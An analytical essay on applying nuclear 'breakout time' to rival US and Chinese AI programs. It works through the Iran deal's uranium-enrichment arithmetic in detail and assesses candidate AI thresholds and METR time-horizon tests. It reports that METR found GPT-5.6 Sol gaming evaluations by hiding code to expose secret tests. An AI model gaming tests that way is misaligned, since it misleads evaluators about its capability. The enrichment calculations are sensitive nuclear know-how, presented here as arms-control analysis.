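# Breakout time as a measure of reassurance between rival AI programs

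## What breakout time means and why a rival might ask for it

In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium for one bomb after deciding to do so. The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers aimed to keep that time to at least a year, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond.

A national AI program could also have a breakout time, provided that someone can name a starting point and a threshold. Breakout time is how long the program would need to get from one to the other if it hurried. The starting point is the trained models, chips and research knowledge the program has on the day it abandons restraint. The threshold is a capability that the parties to an agreement have chosen, such as an AI system that can do AI research without human help.

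Breakout time describes what a state could do after a decision it may never take. It applies to one program under one set of limits, so the United States and China would each have their own figure. It also depends on how the state breaks out. A state could expel the inspectors and use all its declared data centres, or it could run a covert project (nuclear writers say "sneak-out") on chips it had kept hidden. The open route would usually be faster because it uses more chips, but the other side would see it begin.

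The nuclear comparison is weakest in defining the end point. Physicists can calculate in advance how much fissile material a bomb needs. Nobody has yet built an AI system that would count as the threshold, so negotiators would have to define the threshold by what such a system could do.

### Forecast, lead and catch-up time

People also measure AI rivalry with three other figures, all in months, that are easy to mistake for breakout time.

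A forecast estimates when a program will reach the threshold at the normal pace of development, with no agreement in force and no special hurry. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) studies a pause using a scenario in which an AI company developing at full speed still gives 45 percent of its computing power to customers. A state in a hurry could take that share for research, which would make the breakout time shorter than the forecast. The breakout time could also be longer than the forecast if the agreement had put many of the state's chips under seal.

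A country's lead over a rival is the time since its AI program was where the rival's is now. It describes the past, over a period when both programs were advancing.

Catch-up time is how long a follower that secretly resumes work would need to reach the leader's frozen level. Gan argues that it is usually longer than the lead, because a follower advances partly on knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. In his scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has halted. Catch-up time also runs only to the leader's level, which may be far below the threshold.

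An invented case shows how the four figures can differ. Capability is measured on a scale where the threshold is 100. When a pause begins, Country A is at 60 and Country B is at 50, and both have been gaining 2 points a month. In a breakout, A would drop its commercial work and gain 2.5 points a month. B, working in secret and with nothing new to learn from A, would average 1.25 points a month until it caught up with A.

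| Figure | Working | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A at normal pace | 40 points at 2 a month | 20 |
| Breakout time of A | 40 points at 2.5 a month | 16 |
| Lead of A over B | 10 points at 2 a month | 5 |
| Catch-up time of B | 10 points at 1.25 a month | 8 |

B also has a breakout time. If it gained 1 point a month after catching up, it would need 8 months to reach 60 and another 40 to reach 100, or 48 in all.

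Officials in B who mistook the forecast for the breakout time would think they had four months more than they do. Officials in A who mistook their five-month lead for B's catch-up time might abandon the pause three months earlier than they needed to. The worst mistake would be to take B's catch-up time for its breakout time, because A might then damage B's data centres to stop something it believed was eight months away but was really four years away.

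The case uses constant speeds to keep the arithmetic simple, but it does show that negotiators can change breakout time. If the agreement had sealed enough of A's chips to cut its breakout pace to 1.6 points a month, A's breakout time would be 25 months.

### What goes into the estimate

Compute is the computing power that a program uses for AI, and the term usually includes the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Analysts measure it in two units. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run (the process that produces a model) is the total number of FLOP it uses. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 that can do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. A chip three times as fast counts as three H100-equivalents.

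Running time converts a number of H100-equivalents into total FLOP. Ten thousand H100-equivalents running at full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs get noticeably less from their chips.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a program needs to reach a given capability. If a new training method gets the same result from half the compute, efficiency has doubled, and the program is as well off as if it had doubled its chips. Analysts therefore often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute. An inspector who only counts chips would miss gains in efficiency.

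Research uplift is the factor by which AI systems speed up AI research. With an uplift of 2, a team does in two weeks what used to take it a month.

Uplift is the input with no real nuclear counterpart, because the AI a program is building helps with the rest of its development. Gan assumes that, on the same compute, research runs ten times as fast with a model that surpasses human scientists in every field as with one that only automates the engineering. With compute also growing, his leading program takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance between those two models and about 3 to cover the second. He offers these figures only as assumptions for a scenario. But if they are even roughly right, a pause that starts a little closer to the threshold could have a much shorter breakout time, and each of the 40 points in the invented case above would take less time than the one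 before.

### Why a government would want the number

Suppose a government believes its rival is close to an AI capability that would settle the contest between them. It can race, which may be dangerous for both. It can accept the risk of losing. Or it can try preventive sabotage, damaging the rival's AI program to stop it from reaching that capability first. All three options are bad, and the choice is urgent largely because the government does not know how much time it has.

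If the government believed that its rival's breakout time was long, it would have a fourth option, which is to wait. For example, a rival that agrees to a pause might need 16 months to break out of it. If the government would notice within 3 months and could respond within 4 more, it has 9 months to spare and loses little by leaving the rival alone today. If the rival needed only 6 months, the government could not count on responding in time and would feel pressure to act on suspicion.

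This is the security dilemma, in which one country's effort to protect itself provokes a response that leaves both worse off. Gan argues that both sides can escape it through mutual restraint, which benefits each of them, but that an agreement holds only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

The two sides would ask for different numbers. A follower mostly fears that the leader will cross the threshold first, so it wants to know the leader's breakout time. A leader worries first about losing its position to a secret effort, so it also wants to know the follower's catch-up time. Both worries seem to apply to Washington and Beijing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, judges that the United States is ahead but that China remains close enough to believe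 it can catch up.

Getting the rival to believe the estimate is the harder requirement. The state running a program knows the most about it but has a motive to exaggerate how long a breakout would take, so its rival has little reason to trust its estimate. The rival would need to check for itself how many chips there are, where they are and what the best models can do. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, in 2020 work that Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten the security of the state that grants it. A chip inventory detailed enough to reassure a rival would also help it choose targets to attack.

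Uncertainty makes this worse, because a frightened government will focus on the short end of the range. If the best estimate is 16 months but 5 months is possible, the reassurance is closer to that of a 5-month estimate than a 16-month one. An estimate that turns out to be short, or that shrinks from year to year, may well alarm a rival who had been content not to know.

Breakout also implies a limit to break out of. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear program, and its breakout time was how long it would take to go from those limits to a bomb. The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on AI capability, so for now any estimate of AI breakout time has to start from a hypothetical pause.

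### Where the idea stands in late 2026

So far, the idea of applying breakout time to AI has come from outside analysts. A proposal posted to an internet forum in September 2026 borrowed the design of the Iran agreement and called for a pause that would keep every program at least two to three years from dangerous capabilities. Formal work on pauses has separately reached a similar idea. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China jointly pause frontier research. Semafor compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set politics aside. Gan wrote his November paper partly to set a test that Plan A and similar agreements would have to pass.

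His main measure is catch-up time, since his main case has a clear leader and follower. Rivals of equal capability have no one to catch up to, so for them he asks how long a secret program would need to open a decisive lead. That is breakout time as the term is used here, with the decisive lead as the threshold.

No government appears to have adopted such a standard. Officials may well make such estimates in private, and press coverage would not show it. The two governments' announcements concern accidents and communication.

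At their September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and said it would meet by November. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already led a first session in the United States in September, and that the two sides had set the next one for 27 November.

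In early October, 玉渊谭天, an account with ties to Chinese state television, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on what the November talks would probably cover. It named a shared way of grading AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a larger role for other countries. Grading risks is the closest of these to a breakout standard. According to the commentary, the two governments do not yet share a definition of a "major risk", and without one they could hardly agree on a threshold.

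Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. A breakout figure would be useless under this agreement as it stands. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

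Calls for restraint have grown louder. In 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, was among those who proposed pacing frontier development, and in November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause. VOA reports that Trump opposes any international rule that would "control or stifle" the technology. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

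Washington already acts on one input to breakout time, access to advanced chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* lists this step among the main threats to the thaw. Days later, Bessent said China was probably many years behind in making its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the controls work, they lengthen any Chinese breakout time, but they do not reassure Beijing about the American one.

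## How the Iran deal's one-year figure was calculated and what happened to it

In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, accepting limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. American negotiators designed many of those limits around breakout time. The limits were public, so outsiders can redo the calculation behind the one-year figure.

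The one-year figure is for uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent U-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 percent. Iran raises the share with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) into one stream slightly richer in U-235 and one slightly poorer. Engineers connect the machines in groups called cascades, so that the gas gets richer as it passes from one machine to the next. Plutonium is the other route to a bomb, but the deal required Iran to modify its one suitable reactor. Richard Nephew, a former member of the American negotiating team, wrote in Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* that breakout with plutonium would take years.

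### What a bomb's worth takes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, bases its planning on a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of U-235, or about 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment (25 / 0.9). Experienced weapon states use less. But Iran has never built a bomb and would lose some material in manufacture, so it would probably need the full quantity or more, according to Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020).

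Analysts measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU) and rate a centrifuge by the SWU it performs in a year. The IR-1, Iran's oldest and most common model, performs about 1 SWU a year.

To find the SWU in a bomb, one follows the feed that goes into the machines (F), the product that comes out (P) and the depleted leftovers, or tails (T). No uranium disappears on the way, and neither does any U-235. If x is the share of U-235 in each flow, then:

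- F = P + T
- x_F × F = x_P × P + x_T × T
- SWU = P × V(x_P) + T × V(x_T) − F × V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Physicists devised the function V so that a centrifuge performs about the same number of SWU whatever the enrichment of the gas passing through it. Operators choose how much U-235 to leave in the tails, and leaving less saves feed but takes more SWU.

Here is the sum for 1 kg of 90 percent uranium made from 3.67 percent feed, with 0.3 percent left in the tails:

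- Feed: (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.0367 − 0.003) = 26.6 kg
- Tails: 26.6 − 1 = 25.6 kg
- Work: 1.76 + 25.6 × 5.77 − 26.6 × 3.03 = about 69 SWU

A bomb's worth takes 27.8 times that, or about 1,920 SWU. The table repeats the calculation for other starting materials. Its last column gives the time needed with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, the number the deal allowed to enrich uranium, at 0.9 SWU a year each.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work needed | Time |
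|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 5 months |
| 19.75% | 130 kg | 520 SWU | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 10 days |

Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium comes at the start, so a country with a stock of enriched uranium has already done much of it. Enriching to 3.67 percent takes about 64 percent of the total effort, in line with Nephew's figure of 60 to 70 percent for reaching about 4 percent. Enriching to 20 percent takes about 90 percent. A plant that starts from natural uranium has to process six tonnes and discard nearly all of it, while one that starts at 20 percent handles only 130 kg.

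The formulas above match an independent spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen weapon test. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute used the spreadsheet for Iran. At 0.4 percent tails, the formulas and the spreadsheet both give 170.42 SWU per kilogram from natural uranium, 63.29 from 3.67 percent uranium and 17.70 from 19.75 percent uranium.

### The deal's limits, worked through

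Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed before the deal. The deal left it 6,104, all IR-1s, and limited the number enriching uranium to 5,060 for ten years. For 15 years, Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of UF6 enriched to 3.67 percent. In a breakout, it would enrich that stock first, then switch to natural uranium.

1. Uranium makes up 67.6 percent of the weight of UF6, so 300 kg of the gas holds 203 kg of uranium.
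2. A bomb's worth needs 740 kg at 3.67 percent, so the stock covers 27.4 percent of a bomb. Finishing that part takes 0.274 × 1,920, or about 526 SWU.
3. The other 72.6 percent has to start from natural uranium, which takes 0.726 × 5,360, or about 3,890 SWU.
4. The total is about 4,400 SWU.
5. The machines can do 5,060 × 0.9, or 4,554 SWU a year, so the job takes 0.97 of a year, or 11.6 months.

That is close enough to the year the Obama administration claimed. The calculation leaves out the time Iran would lose rearranging its cascades to reach 90 percent enrichment, which would increase the figure.

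The 0.9 SWU rating was the American one. In the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, Henderson and Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, reported that the United States rated the IR-1 at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU, while Iran rated it at 0.66. The Americans could draw on years of IAEA reports on the machines, and The New York Times reported in 2015 that the United States had its own cascade of IR-1s for testing its assumptions.

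### How far the answer moves

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the sum | SWU needed | SWU a year | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,400 | 4,554 | 11.6 |
| IR-1 rated at 0.66 | 4,400 | 3,340 | 15.9 |
| IR-1 rated at 1.0 | 4,400 | 5,060 | 10.5 |
| IR-1 rated at 1.3 | 4,400 | 6,578 | 8.1 |
| Tails at 0.4% | 3,940 | 4,554 | 10.4 |
| Bomb needs 25 kg of 90% uranium, not 27.8 kg | 3,880 | 4,554 | 10.2 |
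| 1,044 idle IR-1s switched to uranium | 4,400 | 5,494 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 IR-2m machines added at 4 SWU | 4,400 | 8,554 | 6.2 |

The rating of 1.3 comes from Heinonen and Henderson. In 2014 the head of Iran's atomic agency had said that IR-1s yielded just under 2 SWU a year in practice. Heinonen and Henderson took him to be counting by weight of gas, which makes about 1.3 by weight of uranium, and concluded that the true breakout time could be seven or eight months. Nephew replied in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* that Iran had wanted to build up its stock quickly and had little reason to run its machines below capacity, so their average of about 1 SWU a year over eight years was a fair guide. His argument seems stronger, since years of measured output are better evidence than one official's remark. But even a rating of 1 brings the simple calculation below eleven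 months.

The type of centrifuge matters even more. The IR-2m, a later model, has an estimated output of 3 to 5 SWU a year, and Iran already had about 1,000 of them at its Natanz plant. Adding those to the 5,060 IR-1s would have nearly halved the breakout time. Replacing all 5,060 IR-1s with IR-2ms at 4 SWU each would have cut it to 2.6 months without changing the number of machines. Heinonen and Henderson therefore wanted the deal to cap total capacity at 5,000 SWU a year as well as the number of machines. The negotiators addressed this by allowing only IR-1s in production.

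### What the year left out

The calculation covers only the time Iran would need to enrich enough gas for one bomb. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape a core, assemble the other parts and fit the weapon to a missile. Former American officials have said this could take about a year, and an Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 put the whole path to a bomb at about two years. A critique published before the deal by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in Philadelphia called the one-year figure all but meaningless, partly because Iran would need one bomb to test and at least one more to have any deterrent. Defenders of the deal agreed that rushing to build a single bomb made little sense. At 0.9 SWU per machine, enriching enough material for two bombs would have taken about 26 months.

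The one-year calculation covers only the plants that Iran had declared. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* acknowledges that American intelligence agencies thought Iran would more likely use secret ones, and Iran had already built an undeclared enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The deal's defenders relied on inspections to address this risk, because the deal gave the IAEA a right to timely access to undeclared sites. Better centrifuges would make a secret plant easier to hide, because it would need fewer of them. According to FPRI, estimates of the output of the IR-8, a prototype, ran from 7 to 16 times that of an IR-1, so about 320 to 720 IR-8s could match all 5,060 permitted IR-1s.

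Critics and defenders of the deal argued longest over the centrifuges in storage. The deal let Iran keep roughly 13,000 surplus IR-1s as spares, and Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would leave them idle in a breakout. FPRI added that nobody had shown how to disable a centrifuge for long. North Korea had reversed similar steps faster than expected, and analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security could not find even a hypothetical method of disabling centrifuges that would take more than six months to undo.

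Nephew agreed that Iran would use the spares but thought it could not do so quickly. Iran had installed just over 5,000 machines in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the year after, and centrifuges installed in a rush tend to break. Inspectors would also notice thousands of machines leaving storage. He opposed destroying the spares because Iran would then have demanded a factory to replace worn-out machines, and a legal factory could hide purchases for a secret plant.

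Nephew's own numbers can be used to check the one-year figure. If Iran had reinstalled 500 IR-1s a month from the first day, its best yearly pace, and each had worked at 0.9 SWU as soon as it was in place, the machines would have done 4,400 SWU after a little over eight months. That is too fast, because it assumes no breakages and no time spent rearranging cascades. *Coming Up Short*, a simple model from 2026 that its author calls cartoonish, uses a slower pace of about 340 machines a month. In the model, Iran takes seven months to make 1,000 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent, then just under two more to enrich it to 90 percent. The total is about nine months, or closer to a year if the time to reconfigure the cascades is included.

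The deal probably kept Iran eight to twelve months away from producing enough material for one bomb, if it did so openly. The official figure of one year was at the favourable end of that range.

Research on better centrifuges was another gap. In June 2015 Heinonen and Henderson calculated that the machines in Iran's research area at Natanz could do 1,300 to 1,700 SWU a year, enough to cut the breakout time to eight months if the final deal left them running. The calculation above gives about the same result. The final deal allowed only small-scale work with advanced machines, in numbers that Nephew considered too small to matter, but Iran would keep learning how to build them.

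The limits also had end dates. After ten years, in 2025, Iran could begin gradually introducing advanced centrifuges, and in 2030 the cap on its stock of enriched uranium would lapse. Nephew expected breakout time to shorten after that. Hypothetically, if Iran had 5,060 IR-2m centrifuges and 740 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent in 2031, breakout would take about five weeks.

### How soon inspectors would notice

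A year of breakout time gives other governments a year to respond only if they learn of the breakout on the first day. The IAEA generally aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month for unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent reactor fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium. These goals roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, and they guide how often inspectors visit.

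Heinonen's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, published by the Washington Institute, put breakout time at seven to nine months under draft terms that allowed 6,500 centrifuges. If Iran made no effort to hide a breakout, the IAEA would know within about two weeks, and its board would need another week or two to act. If Iran concealed the work, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which laboratories need at least two months to analyse, and a second round to confirm the result would add a month. Other governments might then have three or four months to respond. The final terms were tighter, and subtracting the three months of sampling from the 11.6 months calculated above leaves more than eight months to respond.

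Heinonen also described a "creep-out", in which Iran would let its uranium stock drift above the cap and argue about the reasons. FPRI considered this the weak point of any limit on stocks, because Iran could exceed the limit by not shipping uranium out. A limit on centrifuges is harder to break through inaction.

FPRI doubted that extra time would help much. It argued that the United States or Israel could bomb the plants within weeks, and that a government already rushing to build a bomb was unlikely to be talked out of it. A short breakout time might even deter Iran better, since Tehran would know that force was the only response left. Supporters of the deal worried that leaders with only weeks to act might attack when talks could still have worked.

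### What happened to the year

Before the interim agreement of 2013, analysts put Iran's breakout time at two or three months. Iran then had more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges running and about 200 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 20 percent. Under the 2015 deal the estimate rose to about 12 months, as promised, and in January 2019 the American director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, still gave a similar estimate.

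President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them, telling the IAEA about each step. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. It began enriching to 20 percent in 2021 and later to 60 percent. When the United States left the deal, Iran did not have enough uranium for one bomb. According to a New York Times review described in Ynet's *Trump claims nuclear deal exit stopped Iran bomb, but facts say otherwise*, it later accumulated 11 tons enriched to various levels.

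Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, when Iran's breakout time was close to its shortest. One case cannot show whether a longer breakout time would have kept them from attacking. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and a truce paused it in April.

In May 2026 Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate since the previous summer (published in The Straits Times as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*). They estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, up from three to six months before the June 2025 strikes. These figures include both producing the material and building the weapon, so they do not measure breakout time in the sense of the 2015 deal.

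| When | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, before the interim agreement | 2 to 3 months | Material for one bomb |
| 2016 to early 2019 | About 12 months | Material for one bomb |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Material for one bomb |
| Just before the June 2025 strikes | 3 to 6 months | A finished bomb |
| After the strikes, and again in May 2026 | 9 to 12 months | A finished bomb |

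Iran gained about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent between 2020 and 2025, though someone who missed the change of measure could conclude that nothing had happened. At 42 kg per bomb, that is enough for ten, which matches the IAEA's count. Enriching it to weapons grade would not take a large plant. *Coming Up Short* assumes that each of Iran's IR-6 centrifuges produces 6 SWU a year, and at that rate one cascade of 170 could make enough for the first bomb in about six weeks.

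The 2026 war barely changed the estimate because it left most of this uranium intact. American strikes concentrated on conventional forces, and Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Reuters that the uranium was probably in deep tunnels that American munitions cannot reach. Israel's killing of nuclear scientists may have set the work back further than the estimates suggest, but nobody can measure that effect accurately.

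The 2015 limits would also give a shorter breakout time now. *Coming Up Short* assumes that Iran could install six cascades of IR-6s a month, as it did in 2025, and finds that the old limits would give four to five months. Even a deal that removed every centrifuge and all enriched uranium would give only six or seven. These estimates are crude and assume that Iran still has enough centrifuges or can make them, which is doubtful after the strikes. But it is hard to dispute that the time would be shorter, because Iran has learned to build faster centrifuges and install them more quickly, and limiting what it holds would not remove that knowledge.

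### The position in late 2026

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad to end the war, reopen the Strait of Hormuz and allow 60 days for nuclear talks. Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) notes that the memorandum did not limit Iran's nuclear program. The agreement soon collapsed over the strait. Trump wrote on 12 November that he did not need a deal, and Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that he moved Vice President Vance from the negotiations to domestic issues. Qatar was still trying to restart talks on 1 December, while the United States blockaded Iranian ports, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

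Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the last quarter they visited only the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes did not damage. Four Western governments told the IAEA's board that the agency had lacked "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the highly enriched uranium is, for a year and a half.

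The IAEA thinks about half of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was in tunnels at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that 265 to 287 kg may still be there and up to 80 kg at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without heavy equipment. In November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance.

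Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. In Arutz Sheva's *The threat from Isfahan*, Ephraim Asculai, a veteran of Israel's atomic energy commission, said the strikes may have delayed Iran by no more than two or three years. That is much longer than the American estimate of the time to one bomb, but he was speaking of rebuilding the program.

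### Why anyone could do the sum in 2015

The 2015 calculation worked partly because it had a fixed end point, the amount of uranium needed for a first bomb. People argued over whether that was 27.8 kg or a little less, but the difference changed the estimated breakout time by only a month or so. Physics largely set the amount, and a better design team in Washington or Tehran could have changed it only slightly.

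The output of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges was also known from years of inspection reports, which the Americans could check against centrifuges of their own. Iran's advanced centrifuges had no such record, which is one reason breakout estimates in 2020 ranged from three to six months.

The one-year figure depended above all on inspectors having counted the centrifuges and weighed the uranium. The 300 kg limit on enriched uranium was useful because the IAEA could check it, and when Iran went over the limit in 2019, the agency could report by how much. Since June 2025 the IAEA has had no current figures for the uranium stock or the centrifuges, so although the formulas still hold, nobody outside Iran has reliable numbers to put into them.

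## Choosing the threshold and the starting point

AI has no equivalent of the 27.8 kg of uranium used as the end point in the Iran calculation, so the analyst has to choose an end point, and it should be one that a rival's experts could test for. In late 2026, that choice alone could change a leading American company's breakout time from zero to more than a year.

### Candidate thresholds

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest level in its own Preparedness Framework. If negotiators chose that level as the threshold, at least one developer would have a breakout time of zero, and a threshold that one side has already passed cannot reassure the other. The level also looks too low for this purpose, since Astra did not settle the contest between the United States and China.

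Serious help with biological weapons is another possible threshold because the harm could be enormous, but it is a poor measure of whether one state is about to overpower another. A model that helps a small group make a virus threatens every country, including the one that built the model. This kind of help is also hard to test, because evaluators cannot let anyone make the virus. They have to use exam questions or harmless laboratory work instead, and then argue about what the scores mean.

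The remaining candidates concern AI research and what comes after it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. OpenAI does not seem to have one yet. Its *Research acceleration* reports that its agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Even with a superhuman coder, people would still have to choose the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that it would write code about 100 times as fast but speed up research as a whole only about fivefold.

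Fully automated AI research is the next step. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The AI Futures Project, where they work, calls AI that reaches this point a superhuman AI researcher. It uses "TED-AI" (top-expert-dominating AI) for systems better than top human experts at virtually everything.

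The table gives forecasts for each candidate, counted from December 2026. They assume the normal pace of development, so they are not breakout times.

| Threshold | Forecast | Months away |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | Reached in September 2026 | 0 |
| Serious help with biological weapons | Depends on the wording and the test | No agreed figure |
| Superhuman coder | About 4 months before automated research, by the 2025 medians | Up to about 14 |
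| Fully automated AI research | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method | 2 to 18 |
| TED-AI | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 | Roughly even odds of 13 or fewer |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less sure about the dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

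Fully automated research seems the best of the five thresholds. A superhuman coder would be a useful warning, but a rival could hardly treat it as the end of the contest. TED-AI comes too late, because by then the leader might have spent months using automated researchers to improve its own systems while a rival counting down to TED-AI thought it still had time.

It is hard to tell when a company has reached the threshold. No outsider can watch a company choose between its staff and its AI. Companies also write their own definitions, and informed people interpret them differently. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

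### Why current tests make poor end points

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of AI progress, so negotiators might use it to set a threshold that both sides could test. METR's researchers time skilled people on software tasks and have an AI agent attempt each task six times. They then fit a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time.

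In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. One reason is that few of those tasks were long. In METR's January 2026 update, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer.

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case the model hid code in its early submissions to expose a task's secret tests. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored these attempts:

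- counted as failures, METR's usual rule: 11.3 hours
- discarded: 71 hours
- counted as successes: over 270 hours

To see how this affects breakout time, suppose the threshold were a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, and the horizon doubled every four months, as in METR's original chart.

| Scoring of cheating | Time horizon | Doublings needed | Months to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
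| Failures | 11.3 hours | 7.5 | 30 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 4.8 | 19 |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Under 2.9 | Under 12 |

Changing the scoring rule changes the answer by a year and a half, far more than any single change in the Iran table. The middle estimate also has a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, which includes the 2,000-hour threshold, so the model might already have passed it. Ordinary errors matter much less. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 percent, which would add little more than a month here.

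METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged, based on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model could not fully automate AI research. That judgment may well have been right, but a rival government would have had to take OpenAI's scores on trust.

In November METR published a new version with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is less than two of the three figures for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A careless comparison of the two versions could therefore suggest that OpenAI's models had become less capable.

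The longer tasks help, but they do not settle whether AI can do research unaided. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Tests like this are closer to the skill that matters, but they depend on the markers' judgment, and each side would want its own markers. The title of METR's update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes research-related abilities as "getting harder to measure".

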